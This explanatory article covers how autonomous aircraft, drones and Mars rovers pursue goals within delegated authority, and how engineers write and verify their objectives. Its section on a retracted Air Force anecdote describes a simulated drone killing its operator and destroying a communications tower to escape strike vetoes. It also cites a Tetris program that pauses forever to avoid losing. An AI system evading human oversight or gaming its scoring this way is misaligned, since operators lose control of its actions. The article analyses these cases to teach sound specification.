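# How autonomous aircraft and spacecraft decide and act on goals, and how to show that they follow their objectives

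## What an autonomous aerospace system is and what has to be shown about it

An autonomous aerospace system is an aircraft, spacecraft or planetary rover that chooses its own actions to pursue goals people have given it. Designers use such systems where a human controller cannot do the job remotely. Fong (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, a set of NASA slides, lists the usual reasons: decisions are needed faster than the radio link allows, an urgent problem must be handled on board, or the vehicle holds far more data than it can transmit. These conditions also often prevent people from checking each decision before it takes effect, so much of their confidence in the vehicle has to come beforehand, from evidence about how it will choose.

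Engineers have not settled on one definition of an autonomous aerospace system. Zacharias (2024) acknowledged this in *Agility Matters* when he introduced a new task force on autonomy at the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), the field's professional society in the United States. At the time, the task force referred to "a robotic air or space system". Its June 2025 white paper, *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research and Development Priorities* (AIAA, 2025), drops "robotic" and defines an autonomous aerospace system as one that "achieves goals within delegated and bounded authority" and needs little or no outside control to do so.

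The most important term in that definition is "authority". The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), written for the US Department of Defense, treats autonomy as the result of delegation. A person with the power to make a decision, such as a pilot, flight controller or mission manager, delegates it to an authorised entity, which may then act within specific boundaries. Delegated authority is the set of decisions the system may take without asking, and the bounds limit how it may take them. The board also remarks that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense.

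One example is Emergency Autoland, a Garmin system that lands a small aeroplane when the pilot no longer can. According to *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) safety notice for other pilots, Autoland has authority, once active, to choose the airport and runway, fly there, make the radio calls and land. It may select only airports with a published satellite-navigation approach, and it must keep clear of prohibited areas, known terrain and obstacles, and significant weather. It may cross an international border, and it does not avoid restricted areas or temporary flight restrictions. A pilot who recovers can take back control at any time, as Franklin (2021) explains in *Emergency Autoland*, written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

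Some entries in the FAA's list of what Autoland does not do are blind spots, where the system lacks information, rather than bounds that a designer chooses and can test against. Autoland does not check notices about closed or shortened runways, cannot detect other traffic, and has no information about people or equipment on the runway. An aircraft could therefore stay within all its bounds and still land on a closed runway.

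### Automation, autonomy and advice

Fong's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (NASA, 2018), a catalogue of the functions that autonomy requires, defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. It distinguishes autonomy from artificial intelligence, which an autonomous system may use, and from automation, which is often a building block of autonomy. An automated system needs command and control, such as a sequence of instructions that people planned in advance. An autonomous system must be self-directed, so that it can pursue a goal, and self-sufficient, so that it can do so alone. Fong's example of automation is the A-Train, a coordinated group of Earth-observing satellites that follow one another along the same orbital track. His example of autonomy is the Curiosity rover, which can drive from point to point on Mars using stereo vision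 and its own path planning.

The Defense Science Board sets a stricter test, under which a system governed by prescriptive rules that permit no deviation is merely automated, while an autonomous one must compose and select among courses of action using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. Taken literally, the first half of this test excludes too much, because every computer program follows rules. AIAA points out that even a neural network controller, which may try actions at random while it learns, will probably give the same response to the same state once trained. A more workable reading is that a system is automated if people fixed its actions beforehand, and autonomous if they fixed its goal and limits and it derives its actions from the circumstances it meets. The difference is one of degree, and a long enough list of if-then instructions will blur it.

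An autonomous aircraft or spacecraft can have a crew. NASA counts personnel and procedures as parts of a system, along with hardware and software, and states that autonomous systems are not limited to "unmanned capability". Fong adds that decision-support software can make one group of people more independent of another, such as mission control. Autonomy in this sense is always independence from a particular outside controller, and AIAA's removal of "robotic" fits that view.

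The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on an airliner warns pilots of nearby aircraft and may issue a resolution advisory, a recommendation to climb or descend. AIAA classes it as a decision aid because the pilot makes the decision and moves the controls. An automatic collision avoidance system that detects the danger, performs the manoeuvre and then returns control is an agent, meaning the part of a system that makes decisions, or the whole vehicle seen as a decision-maker. The two systems might run very similar calculations, but their makers have to show different things because only the decision aid relies on a pilot to act on its output. That pilot may catch a bad recommendation, but may also wrongly ignore a good one. The automatic system carries out its decisions, including bad ones, without a pilot checking them first.

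### One cycle on one aircraft

NASA's taxonomy sorts 22 functions under four headings. The first two, "situation and self awareness" and "reasoning and acting", cover what a single vehicle does from moment to moment. The third covers collaboration, and the fourth covers the engineering that makes the other functions dependable. Autoland performs functions under the first two headings within a few seconds.

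It begins with sensing. Franklin describes how the avionics monitor the pilot's activity, the aircraft's attitude (its orientation in the air) and the cabin pressure. From such readings the software computes a state estimate, its picture of itself and its surroundings. The most important item in that picture is whether the pilot can still fly. The decision-making software represents an item like this as a belief, which it has to infer. If the aircraft is flying erratically, Autoland first steadies it and then checks whether the pilot responds. It makes the same check after an automatic emergency descent. If the pilot doesn't respond, the software treats the pilot as incapacitated. A passenger can make this inference unnecessary by pressing a button.

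The system next chooses a destination, mainly from suitable airports within 200 nautical miles. According to *Garmin Autoland*, an article in the trade magazine Twin & Turbine, the algorithm weights criteria such as fuel on board, runway length, terrain, live weather and whether the airport has a control tower, then ranks the airports and picks the best, all within 0.8 seconds. Garmin's engineers designed the weighting to reproduce the many separate judgements a pilot makes in such a situation.

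The system then acts by setting the transponder to the emergency code and broadcasting a Mayday. Twenty-five seconds later, it announces its destination and starts manoeuvring towards it. The FAA says the pause gives air traffic control time to move conflicting aircraft. Autoland flies to the start of the approach, lowers the flaps and landing gear, raises the nose just before touchdown, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. The system keeps sensing throughout, so it can start the cycle again. If rain or snow at the chosen airport exceeds the permitted level, the software selects another airport. If the aircraft loses the satellite signal, it flies straight on and does not attempt to land until the signal returns.

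Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used outside testing on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes the flight, relying largely on the operator's statement. A King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. Autoland engaged, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, reported "pilot incapacitation" to the tower controller by radio and landed safely. Neither pilot was incapacitated. They had decided to leave the system engaged because of cloud, ice, mountains and the unexplained loss of pressure, and they watched it, ready to take over. The radio message came from a fixed script that has no other explanation for a pilot not using the controls. The system acted well on a false premise, so a safe landing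 cannot by itself show that an agent assessed its situation correctly.

### Three layers, and where the decision sits

The vehicle usually makes decisions in layers, each with its own assumptions and simplified model of the world. AIAA describes three layers and compares them to ranks in an army, but says designers may divide the work differently.

The top layer makes mission decisions. It receives goals and limited authority from the human operator, selects objectives and constraints, and may also order activities and allocate resources such as power or fuel. An objective is what the agent is meant to achieve, including the limits it must respect. A constraint is a condition that must hold whatever the benefit of breaking it. This layer's role is like that of a general, who has wide discretion but still answers to someone. It typically uses some form of logic or a specialised language, which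 are among the notations engineers can use to write goals.

The next layer, guidance and planning, receives tasks and mission requirements from above and turns them into a path or trajectory that reaches the desired state, usually a location, without violating the constraints. It sends back the status of the task and whether the task is feasible.

The lowest layer, feedback control, receives the path and makes the vehicle follow it. The controller repeatedly compares the aircraft's actual motion with the intended motion and moves the control surfaces or throttle to reduce the difference. Engineers describe this layer using physics, mostly differential equations. AIAA expects that most people would call it automated.

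In Autoland, the top layer would roughly be responsible for choosing the airport, the middle layer for the route and approach, and the bottom layer for moving the throttle and flight controls. The decision to land at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan is harder to assign to a single layer. The ranking algorithm picked the airport using weights that Garmin's engineers had set long before. The sequence started when cabin pressure crossed a threshold, and two conscious pilots chose to let it run. The outcome therefore depended on the engineers and pilots as well as the software.

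AIAA concedes that engineers have no accepted way to pinpoint where autonomous decisions occur, because autonomy depends heavily on the application and can occur in several layers and several cooperating agents at the same time. NASA's taxonomy supports this: a rover navigating a surface may use six of the listed functions, from perception to motion planning and control. Faults in lower layers can also change decisions in higher ones. In NASA's examples, when a mechanical fault limits a vehicle's motion, the mission planner chooses new objectives. Fong describes how these parts usually interact. A planner orders the tasks, a separate step checks the plan against its constraints, and an executive (the program that carries out the plan) starts the tasks, detects which ones fail and requests a new plan.

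Evidence about one layer can depend on untested assumptions about another. A proof about the planner may assume that the controller can fly any path it receives, while a test of the controller may assume that the planner never commands an impossible turn. Each result can be sound and the vehicle can still misbehave if nobody has checked that these assumptions hold. AIAA therefore treats the ability to trace requirements and dependencies across layers as one of the crucial issues in a layered design.

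### The question and the words for answering it

AIAA's task force considers it exceptionally important, when safety or the mission is at stake, to ask how anyone can know that an autonomous agent will act acceptably. It defines acceptable action as action that follows both the agent's individual objectives and the collaborative objectives of the overall system. Individual objectives are those that people assign to a single vehicle, while collaborative objectives belong to the wider system of vehicles and people, and each member contributes to them.

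The King Air's individual objective was to get two people safely onto a runway, and its collaborative objective was to do that while every other aircraft near Denver stayed safe. Autoland helped with the collaborative objective by announcing its intentions, but it cannot act on a controller's instructions, so other people had to do nearly all the adjusting. The tower cleared the aircraft to land on any runway, closed the airport and told another pilot to hold. A vehicle can therefore meet its individual objective completely and rely on other people to meet the collaborative one. AIAA's white paper deals mainly with single vehicles and sets swarms aside, although its question covers both.

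The question also takes for granted that the objectives are the right ones. An agent that faithfully pursues a badly chosen goal accords with its objectives and may still do harm. Engineers therefore keep apart several words that everyday speech runs together, and AIAA complains that people in the industry mix them up as well:

- Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements.
- Validation checks that the written requirements are the ones the users need.
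- Assurance is justified confidence, which people gain by methodically gathering and exchanging information, that a system will perform its intended function safely and repeatedly.
- Certification is a finding by the proper authority that a system complies with the applicable legal and design standards.

For Autoland, verification would include confirming that the software never selects an airport without a published satellite approach. Whether the software should ignore notices of closed runways is a question for validation, because checking it against a requirement that omits those notices can't answer it. Garmin had test pilots examine the airports the algorithm chose, which is validation by expert judgement. Garmin had also completed 800 flights in one aircraft type by the spring of 2019, and certification on the first three types followed in 2020. For one of them, the Daher TBM 940,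 French air traffic services took part in the first test of the full system. Franklin still calls the effect on air traffic management one of the most challenging parts of Autoland, and asks air traffic control organisations to decide for themselves what their controllers should do when such an aircraft arrives.

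## How objectives, limits and authority are written down

Before anyone can check whether a drone follows its objectives, someone has to write them in a form that software can use. An ordinary instruction such as "photograph the site, come straight home and keep out of the closed zone" mixes several kinds of statement that the software has to treat differently.

### Goals, constraints, preferences and authority

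A goal is a result that the agent has to bring about. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes transient goals from invariant goals. An agent has to reach a transient goal only once, as when a car parks or charges its battery to 80%. An invariant goal, such as avoiding collisions, has to hold the whole time, so it is a constraint. An agent needs both kinds, because a car whose only goal was to avoid collisions could meet it by never leaving the garage.

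Sifakis uses "physical constraint" to mean a limit that no agent can break, such as a concrete barrier across a road. He uses "norm" for a rule that an agent can break, such as a red light, and an agent that does so may face a sanction. A closed airspace zone is like a red light because nothing physical keeps a drone out. Whether the zone works as a constraint therefore depends on how people write it down and what the software does with it.

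A preference ranks outcomes that are all acceptable. For example, a traveller can reach a city by train or plane, which differ in travel time and price, and a preference determines which to take. A preference can override another preference but never a constraint.

Authority is about who decides. Sifakis says it covers what an agent may do and what it may require of others, giving the example of a broker who may execute trades within set limits. Two drones could fly the same path and take the same picture, but only one exceed its authority, because it was supposed to ask before changing its route and didn't. To find that breach, an investigator needs a record of the decisions as well as the flight path.

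The survey drone's goals are to photograph a site and return home, and its constraint is to stay out of a closed zone. Its operator prefers a short flight. The drone has authority to choose its route, but must get approval before photographing a different site.

### The mission in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens over time. It starts from atomic propositions, which are simple statements that are true or false at each step of the flight. The drone needs three. "Photo" is true when it takes the picture, "home" when it is at its base, and "zone" when it is inside the closed zone. The mission then becomes:

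F photo ∧ F home ∧ G ¬zone

F ("finally") means that the statement after it is true now or at some later step. G ("globally") means that the statement after it is true now and at every later step. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The whole line means "eventually photo, and eventually home, and always not in the zone". *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of the same form for a robot that must visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2.

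F ("eventually") suits goals that the drone reaches once, and G ("always") suits conditions that it keeps throughout. Entering the zone for even one step permanently violates G ¬zone, but no single step can violate F photo, because the drone might still take the picture later. F sets no deadline, so an operator who needs the picture by noon has to specify that separately.

The formula also contains a mistake. The drone starts at home, so "eventually home" is already true before take-off. The drone could fly to the site, take its picture, land in a field and stay there, and still satisfy the formula.

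*Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar mistake. An expert wants a robot to visit the kitchen before the office and writes F(kitchen ∧ F office), meaning that at some step the robot is in the kitchen and at that step or later it is in the office. This formula still allows the robot to go to the office first, then the kitchen, then the office again. The paper's correction adds (¬office) U kitchen, where U means "until". The robot must now stay out of the office at every step before it first reaches the kitchen, and it must reach the kitchen at some point.

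The nested part of that formula repairs the drone's mission:

F(photo ∧ F home) ∧ G ¬zone

Now the drone has to be home at some step after the picture. Adding the correction from the kitchen example as well would make the formula impossible for any flight to satisfy, because (¬home) U photo requires the drone to be away from home at every step before the picture, and the drone starts at home. The right formula therefore depends on where the vehicle starts, which isn't given in the spoken instruction. If the operator also wants the drone to stay home once it is back, the formula should end with F G home, "eventually always home".

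The same notation can express part of the drone's authority. G(new_site → approved), where the arrow stands for "if … then", means that whenever the drone switches to another site, it has approval at that step. The formula doesn't specify who may give the approval or what happens if nobody answers.

### The same mission as a cost

A flight either satisfies a temporal logic formula or doesn't, so the formula treats a 40-minute flight and a 100-minute flight alike. Engineers can express the operator's preference for short flights with a cost function, which gives each possible flight a number:

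J = T + 500Z + 1000M + 2000L

J is the total penalty, and the planner looks for the flight that makes it smallest. T is the flight time in minutes, so each minute adds 1 to J. Z is 1 if the drone enters the zone, M is 1 if it misses the picture, and L is 1 if it fails to get home; each is otherwise 0. The M and L terms are needed because without them J would be lowest if the drone never took off.

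Suppose the drone can take a long route that lasts 100 minutes and stays well clear of the zone, so that J is 100. It can also take a 40-minute shortcut along the zone's edge, with a 10% chance that the wind pushes it inside. With a penalty of 500 for entering the zone, the shortcut's expected J, the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 40 + 0.1 × 500 = 90. A planner that minimises J therefore takes the shortcut, although a constraint against entering the zone would forbid it.

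Raising the penalty lowers the risk at which the planner will accept the shortcut. At a 10% risk, the two routes score the same with a penalty of 600. With a penalty of 10,000, the planner rejects the shortcut at that risk but accepts it once the risk falls below 0.6%. With any finite penalty, the planner will still accept some chance of breaking the rule if the saving is large enough relative to the risk.

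The weights also interact in ways their author may not have noticed. If the only way to the site led through the zone, a 40-minute flight would carry a total penalty of 540, while staying at home without the picture would carry one of 1000, so the drone would enter the zone on purpose. Sifakis calls weighing the gain from breaking a norm against the sanction a classic trade-off. That is a sensible way to treat a parking fine, but a poor way to treat a zone that people closed because a rescue helicopter is working there.

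The constraint G ¬zone applies to a completed flight, and nine out of ten shortcut flights would satisfy it. It rules out the shortcut only if the planner must reject any route that might enter the zone. Applied strictly, that rule could ground the drone, because almost every flight near the zone carries some risk of entry. One remedy is to cap the risk, for instance at a 0.1% chance of entry per flight. The cap is still a constraint, although on a probability, because the shortcut's 10% chance of entry exceeds it no matter how much time the shortcut saves.

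### The same mission as a planner's list

Neither the formula nor the cost function mentions the battery. A planner in the mission layer can take account of it by working from a list of goals, activities and limits. The survey drone has two goals, that the picture is in memory and that the drone is at home when the plan ends. It starts at home with 125 units of battery, uses one unit a minute, and must never drop below 20. Its activities are:

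| Activity | Needed beforehand | Time | Battery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly out around the zone | Drone at home | 48 minutes | 48 units | Drone at site |
| Take the picture | Drone at site | 4 minutes | 4 units | Picture in memory |
| Fly back around the zone | Drone at site | 48 minutes | 48 units | Drone at home |

The planner searches for an order in which the conditions for each activity are met before it starts and the battery stays above its limit. Here the only sensible plan is to fly out, take the picture and fly back, which takes 100 minutes and leaves 25 units of battery. The problem with "eventually home" doesn't arise, because the goals apply to the end of the plan. The planner can't choose the shortcut, however much it would save, because it isn't in the table. This keeps the plan out of the zone, but the drone could still enter it if the wind blows it off course.

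Sifakis would class the battery limit as an operating condition, which must hold inside the agent before it can pursue its goals. When such a condition fails, the agent gives itself a new goal. In his example, a self-driving car with less than 15% charge chooses between two charging stations and a return to base. An agent that may create its own goals can interrupt the goals people gave it, so the operator has to decide in advance how far its authority to create goals extends.

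### When the objectives conflict

Suppose strong wind raises battery use to 1.5 units a minute. The 100-minute plan now needs 150 units, and the battery holds 125. The shortcut would need only 60, but the constraint rules it out. No plan meets every requirement, so at least one must be relaxed, and the drone can choose properly only if people have told it which.

A planner's objectives can be prioritized with weights, which have the drawbacks already described, or with a strict order. In a strict order, the planner compares its options on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break a tie. Sifakis's self-driving car combines the two methods. It always puts safety before comfort, and it weights comfort and efficiency according to passengers' preferences.

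In strict order of priority, the survey drone's objectives might be to stay out of the zone, get home with the battery reserve intact, take the picture, and save time. In the strong wind, the drone correctly follows this order by staying at home. If the operator ranks taking the picture above returning home and keeping the reserve, the drone correctly follows the new order by flying out and taking the picture, which uses 78 units. It then comes down short of home because it has 47 units left and the return needs 72.

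Some missions do use an order like that one. AIAA gives the example of a military reconnaissance drone whose operators rank collecting and transmitting images above its survival, and adds that sacrificing a vehicle is acceptable on some missions if the mission achieves its purpose. Commanders may even prefer that a vehicle be destroyed rather than captured with its technology. On deep-space missions, too, the data can be the most valuable product, and losing it may be the most serious hazard. In that case, engineers build redundancy into the systems that acquire, process, store and transmit the data.

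Ranking the data above the vehicle changes the goal. A picture stored on a wrecked drone is useless, so "picture in memory" has to become "picture received on the ground". The ranking also changes which emergency responses make sense. An uncrewed aircraft in trouble may circle until its operators regain contact, at the risk of running out of fuel and crashing. That risk can be tolerable once the aircraft has sent its pictures. AIAA points out that circling is not viable with people on board or an enemy nearby. The ranking also has to include bystanders, whom "data above vehicle" leaves out, because a drone that comes down short of home might hit someone.

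### What people write and what they mean

The field landing and the deliberate flight into the zone both happen because the software follows a written objective that misstates the intended one or leaves part of it out.

Menghi and colleagues trace the gap to two problems. Ordinary language is ambiguous, so "visit the kitchen and the office" may or may not imply an order. And even someone who knows exactly what they want can write the wrong formula. To address both problems, the researchers drew up a catalogue of 22 ready-made patterns for mobile robots, based on 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature. It contains three versions of visiting places in sequence. One allows early visits to later places, another forbids them, and the strictest also forbids repeat visits to a place before the robot moves on to the next. An engineer who has to pick one must consider which is intended.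 The researchers also examined 441 further requirements, nearly all from tools that practitioners use, and found most of them ambiguous. The patterns could express 1,154 of 1,251 existing formal specifications.

Language models can now translate instructions into formulas, with mixed results. Schön and colleagues tested two leading models on 678 instructions for a robot that visits places, moves objects and takes photos. Claude Opus 5.5 produced a correct formula for 91.0% of them and GPT-6 Astra for 88.5%. On nested formulas, in which one timing condition sits inside another, they scored 74.0% and 73.3%. Both did better, at 97.2% and 96.2%, on commands for a mine rover with a fixed vocabulary of 36 propositions. A small translator that the researchers trained to run on board scored 95.4% on the same commands. These results suggest that limiting what an operator can ask for improves accuracy,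 although the three tests differed in other ways too and each large model was run only once.

An error rate of 9% is high for an aircraft, and the errors may be hard to spot. The researchers designed their translator to output only well-formed formulas, so checking the syntax won't reveal a wrong one. They also designed it to work without asking the user for clarification, so it can only guess when an instruction is ambiguous.

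These scores also measure only whether a translation is equivalent to a reference formula, meaning that exactly the same sequences of events satisfy both. They do not measure whether the reference formula describes what an operator would need. Suppose the drone's software sets "photo" to true when the shutter fires. A picture of fog then satisfies the corrected formula, the cost function and the planner's list. Checking the logic won't catch this mistake, because it lies in what "photo" stands for. Validation has to catch it, and that requires someone who knows what the picture is for.

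### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of artificial intelligence test and operations, told a well-known story about a badly written objective at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. According to the society's report, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"*, he described a simulation in which a drone earned points for finding and destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human had the final say on whether to strike. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers taught it that killing the operator would lose points, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

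The society corrected its report on 2 June, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators in a simulation*. Hamilton now said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place, and suggested that Hamilton's remarks had been taken out of context. Both accounts mean that there was no experiment, but the spokesperson's explanation fits badly with Hamilton's quoted words, which included "We were training it in simulation". Hamilton's own explanation, that he misspoke, fits them better.

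The drone example works as an illustration of a faulty objective, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the drone finds ten sites worth 10 points each and the operator vetoes three. Obeying earns 70 points, while killing the operator and destroying all ten sites earns 100. A penalty of 20 points for killing the operator still leaves 80, which is more than the drone gets for obeying. A penalty of 50 leaves only 50, so obeying scores higher than killing the operator. But the drone can still earn 100 by destroying the communications tower and then all ten sites, because the trainers penalised only one way of escaping the veto.

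The War Zone asked why the drone would only "lose points" for attacking friendly forces when its makers could have blocked such attacks, and how a drone that needed human permission to strike could strike without it. Both answers depend on whether the operator's permission was a constraint. Under the constraint G(fire → approved), the drone could not fire without approval, so silence would count as a refusal. Killing the operator would then gain the drone nothing, because no further approvals could arrive, and the attack itself would have needed approval. In Hamilton's version, the drone could strike unless the operator refused. The constraint would still fail if the drone could fake an approval, so it depends on what makes "approved" true, just as the survey mission depends on what makes "photo" true.

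The story is not evidence that a real drone would behave this way, or of how likely that is. Hamilton maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, disagreed. He said in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023) that he did not think it could have happened as described. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon policy official, argued in the same article that the episode should increase confidence in the department because it showed people thinking about hazards early. That reading is generous, since Hamilton had presented the anecdote as a test and then had to withdraw it.

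Paul Scharre, who writes about military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave DefenseScoop a more useful comparison. He said learning systems do surprise their makers, but usually because they take directions literally or find a flaw in the scoring, and rarely because they understand the situation and turn on whoever controls them. His example was a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it would never lose. The Tetris program needed only a pause button, whereas Hamilton's drone would have needed a simulator that modelled the operator and the tower as things it could destroy, and some way to discover that destroying them would stop the vetoes.

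## Planning on board: from state estimate to actions

The survey drone's planner ran once, before take-off, and its plan would work if the flight went as predicted. A Mars rover faces cold, slopes and sand that people can predict only roughly, and it may work for hours before anyone on Earth can respond. Planning on board lets it revise its schedule during those hours.

### A rover with too little battery

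Suppose a rover starts work at 10:00 with 600 watt-hours of energy in its battery. The battery must never fall below 200 watt-hours, which leaves 400 to spend, and for simplicity it doesn't recharge during the day. Scientists have asked for three activities:

| Activity | Needed beforehand | Result | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the rock | Motors warm | Rover at rock | 90 minutes | 180 watt-hours |
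| Analyse the rock | Rover at rock | Analysis in memory | 60 minutes | 140 watt-hours |
| Take a panorama | Camera warm | Panorama in memory | 40 minutes | 120 watt-hours |

As in the survey drone's table, each row models one action and lists its preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and its effects (what the action changes). The planner adds heating wherever a motor or camera needs it, and the energy figures include that heating.

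The three activities need 440 watt-hours, 40 more than the rover can use, so the planner must drop at least one. Dropping the drive would save 180 watt-hours, but the rover would never reach the rock, so the analysis would have to be dropped too. Dropping only the analysis would reduce the total to 300 watt-hours, and dropping only the panorama would reduce it to 320, both within the limit. The scientists ranked the analysis above the panorama, so the planner drops the panorama. It schedules the drive from 10:00 to 11:30 and the analysis from 11:30 to 12:30, and predicts that 280 watt-hours will remain in the battery at the end.

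A planner can try every order of three activities, but ten activities have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so practical planners take shortcuts. Many place activities one at a time. A planner that backtracks can undo an earlier placement when a later activity doesn't fit. Searching without backtracking is faster but can miss a schedule that works. For example, if a planner that can't backtrack has put a panorama at noon, it will reject a cloud observation that is possible only at noon, even though the panorama could have waited until one o'clock.

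The executive takes over at 10:00. It checks the preconditions again, because they may have changed since the planner ran, then tells the controller to start driving and monitors the drive. Suppose the morning is warmer than predicted, so the motors need less heating, and the drive ends at 11:10 after using only 130 watt-hours. The battery now holds 470 watt-hours instead of the expected 420. The planner runs again from this new state estimate and predicts that the battery would hold 330 watt-hours after the analysis and 210 after the panorama. That is above the limit, so the planner puts the panorama back in the plan.

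If soft sand had instead raised the drive's energy use to 270 watt-hours, the battery would have 330 left. The analysis would reduce that to 190, which is below the limit, but the panorama would leave 210. The planner would therefore choose the panorama, and the rover would not analyse the rock it had driven to. This choice still follows the scientists' ranking, because the ranking applies only to plans that stay within the battery limit.

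In both cases the planner built a new schedule from the current state. A planner can instead repair the old schedule by moving, adding or deleting activities until it has no conflicts. Repair can take less computing time when little has changed, and it keeps the schedule closer to the plan that people have already seen.

Both methods rely on the state estimate. If the battery gauge reads 20 watt-hours too high, the schedule that should end at 210 watt-hours really ends at 190, below the 200 watt-hour limit, even though the planner searched correctly. Engineers can protect against this by adding a margin, such as a reserve of 220 watt-hours instead of 200. That margin would also have kept the panorama out of the revised schedule, so the rover would have lost science even on days when the gauge was right.

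### What planners in space have been allowed to decide

NASA first gave a planner of this kind control of a spacecraft in May 1999, when software called Remote Agent ran for parts of a few days on the probe Deep Space 1. Controllers sent it goals instead of a timed list of commands. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, an executive program carried out the schedule, and a diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to infer which parts had failed. Remote Agent could decide when to run the engine and take pictures, and how to work around faulty equipment. Engineers tested its response to faults by simulating several, including a stuck thruster valve. Remote Agent had control only during the experiment. Controllers interrupted the experiment when a software fault stalled it, and later resumed it.

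A planner ran for much longer on Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite that photographed the Earth. For more than a decade, until the satellite retired in 2017, software on board searched new images for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods. When it found one, it could request another image, and a planner called CASPER revised the schedule to make room, dropping a less important observation if necessary. Scientists decided which kinds of event mattered and how much, and left the software to detect them and choose what to drop.

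When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, a team on Earth fixed the time of each of its activities in advance. Since 5 October 2023, software on the rover called On Board Planner has set its daily schedule (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). The old method wasted time because the team had to guess how long activities would take and how cold the motors would be. To be safe, it guessed high, so the rover often finished early and sat idle.

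People still choose the activities, but the planner decides when each one starts, when to heat the equipment and when the rover sleeps. The conference slides *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) explain why these decisions depend on one another. Perseverance uses more power when awake than it receives, so it naps during the day. Motors and instruments must reach a safe temperature before use, and heating them takes longer in the morning, when it is colder. Two activities that use equipment in the same part of the rover can share the heating if they run close together, so moving one can change how much energy the other needs.

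The planner runs when a new plan begins, when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than scheduled, and about once an hour while the rover is awake. It doesn't backtrack, to save computing time, so the people who prepare a plan need to keep the order of its search in mind. They may also have to keep one activity from interfering with another. For instance, an activity that runs long could push a later drive past its latest possible start time, so the team can set a time at which the earlier activity must stop.

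Chien describes several choices that simplified the planner but somewhat reduced its performance. Engineers built a model to predict how long each run of the scheduler would take, which would have let the rover reschedule more effectively, but they left it out because the gain didn't justify the extra flight software and testing. They also replaced a calculation of heating times with a lookup table, because a planner that never returned an answer would be worse than one that sometimes missed the best schedule. The lookup always finishes and takes the same time on every run.

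By 25 September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 Martian days, or sols, and completed 10,688 scheduling cycles, about 16 per sol. One plan included collecting Sapphire Canyon, a rock sample that may preserve evidence of ancient microbial life. Chien reports very few anomalies, and none made the team return to fixed timetables. The team did return to them for solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact.

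Published figures show a modest benefit. People on Earth can mark activities, such as the panorama in the example, as optional, and the rover performs them only if it has resources to spare. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of optional activities ran successfully and added about 7.7% to the other activities. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity, paper finds* (2026) reports a gain in science productivity of more than 10%.

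A count of extra activities leaves out some of the benefit. A rover that finishes with more energy can skip a whole sol of recharging and start later activities sooner. Better timing can also improve the data. SHERLOC, one of the rover's instruments, works best at a certain temperature, but fixed timetables often allowed too much time for warming and overheated it. With the new software, the rover can start heating later on a warm day or take the measurement as soon as the instrument is ready. The figures also don't show whether scientists would have agreed with what the software kept and dropped, since a rover could do more activities and still leave out the wrong ones.

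### Choosing among plans that people wrote

A planner like Perseverance's builds its schedule by searching, while a belief-desire-intention agent usually selects from a library of short plans that programmers wrote in advance. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) defines the agent's three main parts. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, and they may be wrong, as Autoland's belief about the King Air's pilots was. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing.

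One of their examples of a decision that goes beyond ordinary feedback control is a system that detects a burst fuel line and switches valves to bring another line into use. A programmer could write this as a rule:

**If** the goal is "thruster has fuel" **and** the agent believes "line A has burst", **then** close valve A and open valve B.

Suppose the pressure in line A falls below a threshold. Other software turns that reading into the belief "line A has burst". The agent already has the goal of keeping the thruster supplied, so the rule applies, and restoring the supply becomes an intention. The agent sends two commands to the control system, which moves the valves. If the next readings show normal pressure in line B, the agent believes that the thruster has fuel and drops the intention. If the pressure sensor was broken, the agent followed its rule correctly but shut off a healthy line.

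More than one rule can apply at the same time, so their order matters. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives an agent one rule to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow a path if it believes there is a path. If the agent sees both, it should stop, but it will keep following the path if the path rule has higher priority. Dennis says that rules that don't properly cover several things happening at once are typical of the errors her method finds.

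The main advantage of this design is that people can inspect the agent's reasons. After an accident, an investigator could find out what the agent believed, what it was trying to achieve and which rule it applied. Dennis and colleagues expect this to help with certification and with reports on near misses. A long search through possible schedules is harder to explain. But the agent depends on its programmers having foreseen the situation, while a planner can combine known actions in an order that nobody wrote down.

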